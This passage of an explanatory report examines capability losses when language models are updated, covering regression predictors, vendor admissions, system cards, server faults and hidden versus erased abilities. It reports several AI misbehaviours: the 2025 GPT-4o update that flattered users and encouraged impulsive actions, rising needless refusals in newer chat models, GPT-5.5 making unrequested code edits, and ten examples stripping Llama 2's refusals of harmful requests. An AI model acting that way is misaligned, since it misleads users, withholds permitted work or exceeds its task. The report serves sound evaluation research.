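A high value means the new model tends to give an answer that the old model would have been unlikely to give. Other signals compare the two models' full probability distributions for each next token, or their internal activity on the same text.

Sheng and Lu measured each signal by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen flipped item as riskier than a randomly chosen item that stayed correct. Guessing would score 0.5. On MMLU-Pro, the new model's confidence scored between 0.82 and 0.85, and the other warning signals rarely improved on it. Confidence was also usually enough on GSM8K. On MATH, adding likelihood drift improved the predictions in three of the five updates.

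On programming tasks, drift helped more often than the other signals, but not reliably. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, drift raised the score by 0.215 for the Gemma update and lowered it by 0.112 for the Mistral update. These results rest on only 17 and 10 flipped problems, respectively. Combining signals seldom did better than using the best one alone.

Sheng and Lu found that flips on multiple-choice items were concentrated where the old model had been unsure, while on HumanEval the old model's confidence was a poor guide to flips. They hypothesize that the form of the answer explains the difference. A multiple-choice answer depends on a single choice, so the model's probability for that choice contains most of the useful information. A program can fail because of one mistake in otherwise fluent text, and that mistake barely changes a confidence score averaged over hundreds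 of tokens.

Confidence may work so well on multiple-choice items partly because it predicts chance flips. Sheng and Lu took one greedy answer per model, so a tiny change in the weights can flip the answer to an item on which two options are nearly tied, and confidence is also low on those items. Repeated sampling would have filtered out such flips.

The signals are also less useful in practice than these scores suggest, because a customer doesn't know which items the old model would have answered correctly. When Sheng and Lu included all the items, the score for confidence on MMLU-Pro fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. Low confidence shows that the new model may be wrong, but the old model was wrong on many of those items too, so going back to it would not help. The score for drift fell less in some cases, such as from 0.74 to 0.72 for the Llama update on MBPP, another set of programming problems.

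Sheng and Lu then simulated sending the riskiest 10% of items to the old model. The effect on accuracy is

(flips repaired − correct new answers lost) / (all items).

When the new model is better overall, sending random items back to the old model loses more correct answers than it gains, so the routing signal has to identify the items that the old model answers better. For the Gemma update on HumanEval, routing by a signal that compares the two models' token probabilities repaired 5 of the 17 flips. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points, or three problems, so the routing must also have lost two correct answers. For the Llama update on MBPP, routing by drift repaired 31% of flips, but accuracy did not change. For one of the Qwen updates on GSM8K, routing by a token-probability signal repaired 27% of flips but lowered accuracy by 0.3 points.

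Sheng and Lu chose the signals for these trials after seeing how well they worked, so a customer choosing signals in advance should expect worse results. Signals that compare versions also require running both models on every request, which roughly doubles the computation. They use internal probabilities that vendors of closed models generally don't provide.

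## Reports from released systems

Most public evidence of losses in commercial models comes from developers' statements, small informal tests and complaints, because few users send thousands of test prompts to a model before and after an upgrade. A developer can see its own training records and internal tests, and has a commercial reason not to call a new product worse, so an admission is strong evidence that a loss occurred. Test results in which a developer reports a decline are nearly as credible, and they also show how large it was. The reliability of outsiders' comparisons depends on how carefully they tested. Polls and complaints mostly show that people are dissatisfied, and rarely why.

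### Two admissions by OpenAI

On 26 January 2026, at a public meeting with developers, someone asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about feedback that GPT-5.2's writing was "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with GPT-4.5's. "I think we just screwed that up," Altman replied, as quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He said that OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, which he still thought was justified, and that with limited capacity "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another".

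The launch announcements fit this account. In February 2025, OpenAI recommended GPT-4.5 for improving writing. Its announcement of GPT-5.2 emphasised spreadsheets, presentations, code and long projects, and mentioned writing only briefly.

Altman's answer leaves little doubt that the writing got worse, but it doesn't show how much worse or whether better prompts would have helped. The word "neglect" suggests that GPT-5.2 may never have had the training that made GPT-4.5 write well, which would be different from forgetting. Other complaints about the model have less support. Wilkins, in *Sam Altman Says Oops, They Accidentally Made the New Version of ChatGPT*, cites a blogger who also found worse translation and contradictions in long documents, but Altman conceded only that the writing had declined.

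Altman hoped that later GPT-5 models would write much better than GPT-4.5, but gave no date. *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that by April 2026 GPT-5.4 led a short-story benchmark run by the independent tester Lech Mazur. This suggests that OpenAI's models had become competitive at fiction, but it doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 writes better than GPT-4.5, the standard Altman had set.

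OpenAI gave a much fuller account of an earlier failure, an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. The updated model, which OpenAI began releasing on 24 April 2025, flattered people, reinforced their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds to every conversation) late on 27 April to reduce the problem, and began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o the next day.

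OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the change to reinforcement learning. The reward for each answer is a weighted combination of several signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

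An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and approval 0.2, the honest answer has a combined score of 0.74 and the flattering one 0.66. If the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4, the honest answer has 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72, so training now favours flattery even though the main signal still has the larger weight.

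The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests before launch, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than sycophancy. The launch process had no test for sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk. OpenAI launched the update because of the good results, despite the testers' doubts, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

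The A/B test was a weaker check than it appeared because it partly measured success by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward signal used. Training on that signal should therefore improve the model's results on the test.

OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine, so it's hard to say how much weight testers' doubts deserve in general. It promised to block launches over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good, to add sycophancy tests, and to announce even subtle updates. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year, all under the same name, and had not announced this one in advance because it expected the effect to be small.

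### Losses in developers' own test results

Developers often release a new model with a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. The card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, from April 2026, shows a much larger drop than most of those in the previous section. In the test, MRCR v2, a very long conversation contains several nearly identical requests, and the model must reproduce its answer to one of them. According to thezvi, the score on conversations of up to 256,000 tokens fell from 91.9% for Opus 4.6 to 59.2% for Opus 4.7.

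Long context was supposed to be a strength of both models. Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as strong in long-context reasoning, and on Anthropic's launch page for Opus 4.7, a customer praised the new model for its consistent long-context performance. Another test supports the praise. GraphWalks fills the context with a network of points that have meaningless names. The model must either find the points a given number of links away from a starting point, or find its "parents", the points that link to it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Opus 4.8, gives GraphWalks scores for all three:

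| Test and length in tokens | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR v2, 256,000 | 91.9 | 59.2 | not reported |
| MRCR v2, 1 million | 78.3 | 32.2 | not reported |
| GraphWalks, points at a distance, 256,000 | 61.1 | 76.9 | 85.9 |
| GraphWalks, points at a distance, 1 million | 16.3 | 40.3 | 68.1 |
| GraphWalks, parents, 256,000 | 95.4 | 93.6 | 99.3 |
| GraphWalks, parents, 1 million | 48.6 | 56.6 | 83.3 |

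Opus 4.7 was therefore much worse than its predecessor at one long-context task and mostly better at another. thezvi attributes Opus 4.6's high MRCR score to a very large reasoning budget, a setting that Opus 4.7 doesn't support. If so, Opus 4.7 may still have the underlying skill, but customers can no longer use it.

An Anthropic engineer defended phasing out MRCR, arguing that it relies on piling up distractors to trick the model, which isn't how people use long contexts. That criticism may be fair, but some people do need to find one of several similar passages, such as the current version of a contract clause that has been amended four times. The Opus 4.8 card omits MRCR, so those people can't tell from it whether the new model has recovered this ability.

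Smaller declines on system cards are often not real losses. On DeepSearchQA, a set of research tasks that require many web searches, Opus 4.7 first scored 89.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 91.3%. For the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic reran both without context compaction, a method of shortening earlier material to make room for more. Opus 4.7 then scored 89.4% and Opus 4.6 scored 88.7% (each ±1.8 points), so the apparent loss depended on the test setup. Opus 4.8 also scored 0.6 points below Opus 4.7 on the science test GPQA Diamond, but the test has 198 questions, so that is a difference of about one question.

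Some losses don't appear in a card's main table of capability scores. Anthropic found Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads, but reports that its additional safeguards close the gap in practice. A customer who runs the model without those safeguards would be more exposed after the upgrade, even though Opus 4.8 did better on nearly all the capability tests.

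Developers choose which tests to run and which results to publish. A model card with several declines may come from a company that tests more widely or reports more openly, so counting published declines is a poor way to rank companies.

### Small comparisons by outsiders

Mazur's other tests of Opus 4.7, which thezvi reproduces, found losses that the overall scores didn't show. Opus 4.7 scored 57 on the general index from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, up from 53 for Opus 4.6. But its score fell from 80.6 to 72.8 on Mazur's test of recognising the theme that links a few examples. On NYT Connections, a word-grouping puzzle, Opus 4.7 refused more than half the questions. Among those it answered, it was right 90.9% of the time, against 94.7% for Opus 4.6. The refusals are a change in behaviour, and they make the gap in accuracy hard to interpret because the answered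 questions may be easier or harder than the rest. The theme test had no refusals, so it is better evidence of a loss. Opus 4.7 also improved on Mazur's tests of persuasion and of playing a buyout game.

Tao of Mac's *Notes on GPT 5.x Model Regressions* describes five comparisons between GPT-5.5 and the older GPT-5.3-codex, run after the writer noticed GPT-5.5 making unrequested edits to a software project. Each time, he gave both models identical copies of the code and the same request to find and fix errors, and he preferred the older model's work. If the two were equally good, the older one would win all five comparisons only 3% of the time. But he already suspected GPT-5.5 and knew which model had made which changes, and all five runs used the same code and prompt. He calls the result anecdotal, which seems right, especially as GPT-5.3-codex was a coding specialist and GPT-5.5 a general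 model. Still, the unwanted edits resemble the extra actions that Toloka found in the next release, GPT-5.6 Sol.

*When Better Means Less* (2026) is a more systematic comparison of chatgpt-4o-latest, the GPT-4o version that OpenAI was about to retire, with its suggested replacements, gpt-5.1-chat and gpt-5.2-chat. The study collected 2,310 responses from 41 questions, nine longer conversations and 60 requests designed to reveal needless refusals. Refusals rose from 4.0% to 17.7%, and the share of responses with fully original creative content fell from 34.3% to 5.1%. But the newer models were better at staying engaged and using context in longer conversations.

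The study lists two affiliations, independent researcher and Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, so readers can't assume it is a neutral test by outsiders. It also isn't necessarily an official Anthropic study, because it appeared on Zenodo, a repository where anyone can deposit work.

The study's design is strongest for the refusal result. All three models received the same 60 requests, and five AI judges from four providers agreed on the direction of the change. The requests produced 527 scored answers, or about three per request from each model. Answers to the same request tend to agree, so they provide less evidence than answers to 527 separate requests would. Even if they always agreed, the result would amount to about two refused requests out of 60 for the old model and eleven for the new one. If the two models were equally likely to refuse, a difference that large would arise less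 than 2% of the time.

The refusal rate is much less certain. Under a stricter rubric that counted borderline cases, the judges put the rise at 15.2% to 42.8%. The question set is also a poor guide to everyday use. One of the three suites covers sycophancy and empathy, where OpenAI had reason to change its models after the 2025 rollback, so some difference was likely.

Two of the study's conclusions go further than its evidence. It calls the models' benchmark scores "statistically identical" because the difference was not significant (p = 0.135), but a small test can easily miss a real difference. It also proposes that the newer models refuse more because their safety training made them react to keywords instead of meaning. That may be true, but counting refusals can't show it. A better test would put the same keywords into harmless and harmful requests and check whether the models tell them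 apart. The fall in creative output is consistent with Altman's admission about GPT-5.2, though a model that offers an outline where its predecessor wrote a story may still be able to write the story.

### Polls and complaints

In November 2026 the news site Android Authority asked readers whether Google's Gemini had become worse in recent months. Walker (2026) reports in *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore* that of more than 1,200 voters, over 60% said yes, just under 20% said no and 14.6% were unsure. Among voters who use Gemini, nearly 65% said it had become worse.

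The readers chose whether to vote, and the site ran the poll after complaints on Reddit. Let s be the share of all users who think Gemini has become worse, and suppose that they are r times as likely to vote as other users. Their share of the votes is then

rs / (rs + 1 − s).

If 20% of users think Gemini has become worse and they are 7.5 times as likely to vote in the poll as other users, they will cast 65% of the votes. Nobody knows the real ratio, so the poll is weak evidence of how common the opinion is.

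Even if the poll measured opinion accurately, it could not identify a capability loss, because it covered Google's models and its virtual assistant together and did not name two versions to compare. There was also no earlier poll to show how many people would have said "worse" at another time. In the comments, one reader compared Gemini mainly with Claude, but Gemini can seem worse by that comparison if Claude improves and Gemini stays the same. Another reader said Gemini's answers had become about a fifth as comprehensive, and attributed this to Google using less computing power. A user can observe that answers are shorter, but this reader was guessing at the reason.

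Complaints are much more useful when they come with records. In early 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, said that it had deteriorated, and several said they had cancelled their subscriptions (Fortune, 2026). Stella Laurenzo, a developer, published an analysis of 6,852 saved sessions containing 234,760 tool calls (actions such as opening or editing a file). According to InfoQ (2026), the agent in these sessions increasingly edited code without researching it first, and reasoned less deeply. Anthropic later confirmed problems that closely matched these symptoms, though not every claim in the analysis. The records correctly showed a change, but a new model did not cause it.

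### Worse answers without a new model

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to the product in March and April 2026:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, a change meant to save computation introduced a bug. After an hour's idleness, the program should have cleared old reasoning from a session once. It went on clearing it at every turn, so Claude lost track of why it had taken earlier steps. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
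- On 16 April, a new line in the system prompt told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

Customers who used the models directly through the API, the interface for other companies' software, were not affected. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem with the new line in the prompt, but when Anthropic later removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The bug had been hard to find because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and because an unrelated change hid it in most of the sessions that staff were testing.

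The bug also made some people use up their quotas sooner, because the program had to resend material that the server would normally have stored. A user who runs out of quota early, or chooses a lower reasoning setting to avoid doing so, gets worse service even if the model's abilities are the same.

Server faults can do similar damage, and these do reach API customers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three such faults from August and September 2025. Starting on 5 August, the first sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. After a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic, the share rose to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

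A fault that affects few requests can still reach many users. With a 0.8% chance each time, someone who sends 50 requests has a

1 − 0.992⁵⁰ = 33%

chance of meeting the fault at least once. But it barely changes an average. If an affected request succeeds 40% of the time instead of 80%, a fault in 0.8% of requests lowers the overall success rate by only 0.3 points. In reality the harm was less evenly spread than in this calculation, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. Some users therefore had a much worse experience than others, and their reports seemed to conflict.

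The second fault occasionally gave high probability to tokens that made no sense, such as Thai characters in an English answer. The third affected the approximate method that the servers used to find the most probable next tokens quickly. This method should have made mistakes only with unlikely tokens, but a compiler bug sometimes made it drop the most probable one. If the right next token in a program has a probability of 95% and the server drops it, the model must continue with something from the remaining 5%. A workaround had hidden this bug until late August, when Anthropic's engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem.

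Anthropic writes that its tests missed these faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its engineers also had only limited access to users' conversations, for privacy reasons. The company said it would start running quality tests continuously on the servers that customers use. These faults make it somewhat more plausible that server changes affected the comparisons by Xu and Wu and by Toloka.

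When a released model seems to get worse, users often suspect quantisation, which means storing the model's weights with less numerical precision to save memory and computation. Light rounding can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely, and heavy rounding can do more serious damage. A company could quantise a model without changing its name. Anthropic states that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load, but this statement applies only to Anthropic, and outsiders can't check it directly.

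Some complaints may have no technical cause. People often try a new model on tasks that show it off, then give it harder work and learn where it fails, so their opinion of it can fall even if the model hasn't changed. Dissatisfied people are also more likely to post than satisfied ones. Both effects are plausible, but these reports don't measure either.

Sending the same prompts repeatedly through the API, with fixed settings and a fixed model version, would separate some of these explanations:

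| Explanation | What repeated API tests would probably show |
|---|---|
| Server fault | A decline, perhaps on one platform only, that ends when the company fixes it |
| Quantisation | A lasting change from a certain date, possibly too small to detect |
| Changed system prompt or default effort in an app | No change, although the app gives different answers |
| Tighter or faster-draining usage limits | No change in the answers |
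| Novelty wearing off, or unhappy users posting more | No change |

Several of these causes can overlap with a real upgrade. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, the same day it added the harmful line to Claude Code's system prompt, so anyone who judged the new model in Claude Code during its first four days was also seeing the effects of that line. Comparisons with Opus 4.6 depended on which weeks people remembered, because its default effort was high in February, medium in March and high again from 7 April. One user quoted by thezvi found Opus 4.7 worse than "early 4.6". Opus 4.6 may well have been better early on, as that user suggested, but in Claude Code at least part of its decline came from the settings and a bug.

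## Whether a missing ability is erased or only harder to bring out

Once a tester has ruled out server faults and changed settings, a failed test has two possible explanations. Further training may have erased the ability, or it may have changed only the model's default behaviour. The score is the same in both cases, so testers tell them apart by trying to bring the ability back.

| Attempt at recovery | How success could mislead |
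|---|---|
| Reword the prompt | The new wording may give away part of the answer |
| Add worked examples | The model may learn the task from the examples |
| Allow many attempts | Some right answers may be lucky guesses |
| Retrain lightly | The training may teach the ability afresh |

To interpret the results of light retraining, a tester needs a comparison model that never had the ability. If the retrained model reaches a given score after 50 examples and the comparison model takes 1,000, the retrained model had probably kept most of what it needed for the ability. Psychologists use a similar comparison to study human memory, and call the difference "savings".

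### GPT-4 and prime numbers

The best-known dispute of this kind began in July 2023 with *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* by Chen, Zaharia and Zou. They asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The share of correct answers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Some users took this as proof that GPT-4 had got worse.

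Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied on their blog, AI Snake Oil, that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always output "prime" would have scored 100%. When they tested both versions on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, the March version labelled almost all of them prime and the June version labelled almost all of them composite. They concluded that both versions were guessing, and that the study showed a change in behaviour but no loss of capability.

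Chen, Zaharia and Zou then added 500 composite numbers to their test, and in the revised paper accuracy falls from 84.0% to 51.1%. The March version's 84.0% is weak evidence that it could test for primes, although the drop seems to support the original finding because a model that always gives the same answer would score 50%. The researchers drew the composites evenly from all those between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 67% of these are even or end in 5. A model that called those numbers composite and everything else prime would score about 84% without doing any division. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded composites with a factor below 30 to prevent such shortcuts.

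The prompt asked for step-by-step work, and the March version wrote out its reasoning. Its answers averaged 638 characters, against 4 for June. Chen, Zaharia and Zou read eight of the March answers and found the logic mostly sound. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the model listed the possible divisors but did not divide by any of them before concluding that none worked.

A second, more informative test in the revised paper had GPT-4 count the "happy" numbers in a range. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. With the step-by-step instruction, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June. Without it, the March version scored 27.0% and the June version 32.0%. The June version was no worse at answering directly, so the loss came from no longer working through the steps. To find out whether it still could, someone would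 have had to find a prompt that made it do so.

The share of programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. With the extra text removed, the share that passed rose from 52% for the earlier version to 70% for the June one. As with GPT-5.6 Sol on IFBench, the strict score showed a real problem for software that used the output directly, but not a loss of skill.

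The episode showed that a model's response to a fixed prompt can change drastically in three months, but not that GPT-4 had lost a capability. It also did not confirm Narayanan and Kapoor's broader expectation that capabilities stay much the same after pretraining while fine-tuning changes behaviour. Later experiments only partly support that expectation.

### Prompts that change the task

Fine-tuning can make a model treat an old prompt as part of its new task, as happened with the code-trained models that added programs to ordinary answers. Ignoring lucky guesses, a model's chance of a correct answer is

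P(correct) = P(it infers the right task) × P(correct, given the right task).

Suppose fine-tuning lowers the probability that a model identifies the task from 95% to 10%, while the probability that it then does the task correctly stays at 80%. Its score, the product of the two, falls from 76% to 8%, though the model is as good at the task as before. A prompt that makes the task unmistakable would restore most of the score.

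Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed this explanation in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024). Harmon and colleagues summarise its finding as a skew in the task the model infers rather than an erasure of its capabilities.

Chess is a similar case in commercial models. In 2023 people found that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model that continues a text instead of chatting, played at a rating of about 1800, the level of a good club player. Most chat models played terribly. *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now* (Willison, 2024) describes how the blogger Dynomight got GPT-4o to play almost as well by extensively reworking the prompt. Dynomight theorizes that a text-continuing model naturally supplies the next move in a game record, and that recasting the game as a conversation makes the moves much worse.

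Other experiments also found that the prompt mattered. *fine tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation* reports that the chat model gpt-3.5-turbo played chess much better when asked to predict the best next move in games between strong players. In *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, an early ChatGPT model followed the rules when given a special prompt. Without that prompt, by move 8 the model could not produce a legal move.

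These results show that chat models had more chess ability than they displayed, but they don't show that chat training caused the whole gap. GPT-4o and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct are different models, and nobody outside OpenAI could test GPT-4o before its chat training. *Rauno's Shortform* reports that Dynomight found a much smaller gap between base and chat models outside the GPT family. Many of GPT-4's losses to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct also came from proposing illegal moves, which is a different weakness from choosing bad ones.

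### Spurious forgetting

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) defines spurious forgetting as a fall in performance that leaves the underlying knowledge in place. The researchers trained a model from scratch on invented biographies of 100,000 people so that they could control exactly what it knew. Each biography contained six facts, such as a birthday and an employer. They taught the model to answer questions about these people, then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of the new training, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

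They then retrained the model briefly on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Because the two halves did not overlap, the retraining could remind the model how to answer such questions but could not teach it the answers in the test. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% when they retrained the model from 150 steps into the new training, and to 96% when they retrained it from the end of the new training. Most of the facts had survived, though about 4% may not have.

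Their experiment on safety training lacks this safeguard. Ten examples that gave Llama 2 a new, obedient identity lowered its refusal rate for harmful requests from 100% to zero, and ten examples of refusals raised it back to about 99%. The first result shows that the model already had the ability to answer harmful requests, but its habit of refusing hid it. The second is harder to interpret because refusing is simple, and ten examples might be enough to teach it to a model that had never learned it.

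*Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) argues that the damage mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, so retraining only the output layers can reverse it. Zheng and colleagues had earlier emphasized the bottom layers, nearest the input, and found that freezing them raised accuracy on old tasks from 11% to 44%. The two findings are compatible, since a change near the output might compensate for damage nearer the input.

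*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes facts that are hidden from facts that are eroding. Before choosing an answer, a model gives each candidate a score. Suppose it scores Paris 8, Rome 5 and Kraków 4 on an old question, and new training then adds 6 to every answer found in the new data, which includes Kraków but not Paris or Rome. Kraków now wins with 10, but Paris still leads Rome by 3, so the old fact is hidden, not erased, and subtracting the shared 6 points brings it back. In a small model trained on invented biographies, subtracting the shared shift entirely removed the sudden collapse in recall of old facts. A slower erosion remained, caused by changes specific to each fact.

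Palit and colleagues found the same pattern in OLMo 2 1B, a released model, after training it on new facts. When the new facts were about invented people with randomly chosen employers and cities, recall of old facts collapsed, partly recovered as training continued on the new facts alone, and then slowly declined. When the new facts were about real products and their manufacturers, recall of old facts never recovered during training. They think this is because the kind of product hints at the manufacturer, so the shared shift remained useful and nothing in training pushed the model to undo it.

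Most of those old facts were still there. Palit and colleagues recovered them by removing the strongest direction from the change that training had made to each weight matrix. Removing a random direction of the same size did nothing. This is strong evidence that the facts had been hidden, though it comes from one small model and concerns factual recall, not skills such as writing or programming. In the CapTrack experiments, which covered a wider range of abilities, preference optimisation partly restored what instruction tuning had taken away.

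New training sometimes does erase what a model learned earlier. *Forgetting in Language Models* cites estimates that a model can store 2 to 4 bits of information per weight, so a model with 6 million weights could hold at most about 3 megabytes. The researchers trained such a model on 100 billion tokens of text, far more than it could store, and then taught it Spanish. It could not learn Spanish without getting worse at what it had learned before, whereas a model with spare capacity could. The problem may apply to small commercial models, because some developers train these on up to 60,000 tokens per weight, compared with 17,000 in this experiment.

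### Many attempts after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually improves a model's first attempts, but researchers disagree about whether it narrows the range of problems the model can solve given many attempts. They measure this range with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and image problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the originals overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read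 the original model's solutions to 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of them. The pattern persists in newer models. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's first-attempt score by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts, from 66.7% to 63.3%.

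Such a crossing means that the model has become worse at some problems. As Shen and colleagues note, raising a model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt also raises its chance in any number of attempts, so pass@64 could not have fallen if every problem had become easier.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@k falls but dispute what this shows about learning. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, it will almost certainly succeed at least once in 256, so further training on that problem can hardly improve pass@256. The extra training can still make answers less varied and damage performance on other problems. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training data, the average first-attempt score on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2%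 to 70.6%.

After this training, the model solved some problems that the original model had failed 256 times, but it no longer solved a larger number of others, so the gains did not show in the average. A few of the gains may be luck, since a model with a 0.2% chance per attempt will fail all 256 attempts about 60% of the time. A second experiment gives more convincing evidence of gains. Training only on problems that the model had just failed eight times out of eight raised pass@256 above the original model's on difficult benchmarks.

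Other evidence that reinforcement learning lets a model solve new problems comes from tests with fewer attempts. *KARL* (2026) trained a model as an agent for knowledge tasks, and the trained model's best result in two attempts beat the original's best in sixteen. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found gains at 32 attempts when reinforcement learning started directly from a pretraining checkpoint, but not when the model had first been trained on solutions to the same questions. Yue and colleagues saw some original models overtake their trained versions only after hundreds of attempts, so neither result contradicts theirs. But the second result suggests that the outcome depends on what the model has already learned.

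For most released models, the gains from reinforcement learning look more like easier access to existing abilities than new ones. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a model answered correctly only after training, and found that the original model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 trained models with the reasoning models they started from. When answers had to be short, most of the difference came from whether the model finished within the token limit. On one set of problems where training had helped at a limit of about 4,000 tokens, the trained models scored 68% and the originals 44%. With about 64,000 tokens, the originals scored 80%. A tight token limit can therefore make an ability seem absent. Problems that the originals got wrong in all eight attempts accounted for at most 2.1 points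 of any gain.

The evidence for narrowing on individual problems is good, at least in mathematics and programming, but it doesn't show that training erased the missing solutions. Pass@k measures what a model produces with a particular prompt and sampling settings, and a different prompt might bring some of those solutions back.

### Abilities that users cannot reach

Narayanan and Kapoor defended GPT-4 against the claim that it had lost capability, but they also wrote that a hidden ability is "little comfort to a frustrated ChatGPT user". This is largely right for someone deciding whether to upgrade. Kathleen McKeown, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Scientific American that people learn how to prompt a model and have to start again when it changes. Software built on the old prompts may also break.

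How much this matters depends on how hard the ability is to recover. If adding one sentence to the prompt restores it, users can get it back once somebody finds that sentence. Making 64 attempts costs about 64 times as much as making one, and helps only if the user can recognise a right answer. Retraining requires access that many customers don't have, and the edit by Palit and colleagues required the weights from before and after training. If those are the only ways to recover the ability, the customer has lost it for practical purposes.

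The developer still needs to know whether the ability is hidden or erased, because a hidden ability may need only a small correction, while an erased one needs new training. The difference also matters when the ability is dangerous, because the Llama 2 experiment shows that a few examples can bring back something a model had seemed unable to do.

No number of failed attempts can prove that an ability is gone. If a model fails a problem 256 times in a row, its true pass probability with that prompt is probably below 1.2%, but not necessarily zero. The failures also don't show how the model would do with other prompts. Testers would have wrongly concluded that GPT-4o played chess badly if they had tried only chat prompts, and that OLMo 2 had lost its old facts if they had only continued training it on facts about products.

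A failed attempt to recover an ability is stronger evidence that it was erased if the same method has recovered other abilities known to be hidden, or if the model needs as much retraining as one that never had the ability. Even so, the retraining may have built the ability anew without drawing on what remained of the old one. The limit on how much a model can store provides separate evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's skill at recovery. A model trained on more than it can store must have lost something, but the limit doesn't show which of its missing abilities were erased.

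## Finding differences nobody thought to test for

A fixed test suite can find only the losses its builders thought of. Rerunning OpenAI's existing tests would not have revealed GPT-4o's sycophancy, because none of them measured it. Longer lists of abilities, such as CapTrack, cover more, but researchers still write them before seeing how the new model differs from the old one.

In model diffing, researchers run the older and newer models on varied material before deciding what to test for. They use the results to work out how the models might differ, then test whether those differences are real. The name comes from "diff" programs, which show software developers the lines that changed between two versions of a file. Researchers can compare either the models' answers or their internal activity.

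### Comparing answers

VibeCheck, which Lisa Dunlap and colleagues published in 2025, uses an AI model to propose qualities ("vibes") that set two models' answers apart, then checks how well those qualities predict which model wrote an answer. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, built a similar method with five steps:

1. Both models answer the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots.
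2. Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads each pair of answers and lists the differences, such as "Model A is more verbose".
3. A program removes the model names, turns each description into numbers that represent its meaning, and groups similar descriptions into clusters.
4. Gemini summarises each cluster as a hypothesis, such as "gives short answers". The hypothesis is about whichever model most of the descriptions pointed to. If fewer than 65% pointed to the same model, the researchers discard the cluster.
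5. Gemini then acts as a judge. It sees two answers in random order and decides which fits the hypothesis better, or that neither does. It does this first for the original answers and then for answers to 500 new prompts.

The new prompts are needed because anyone who searches through thousands of descriptions will find some patterns that arose by luck. Kempf and colleagues calculate two numbers from them:

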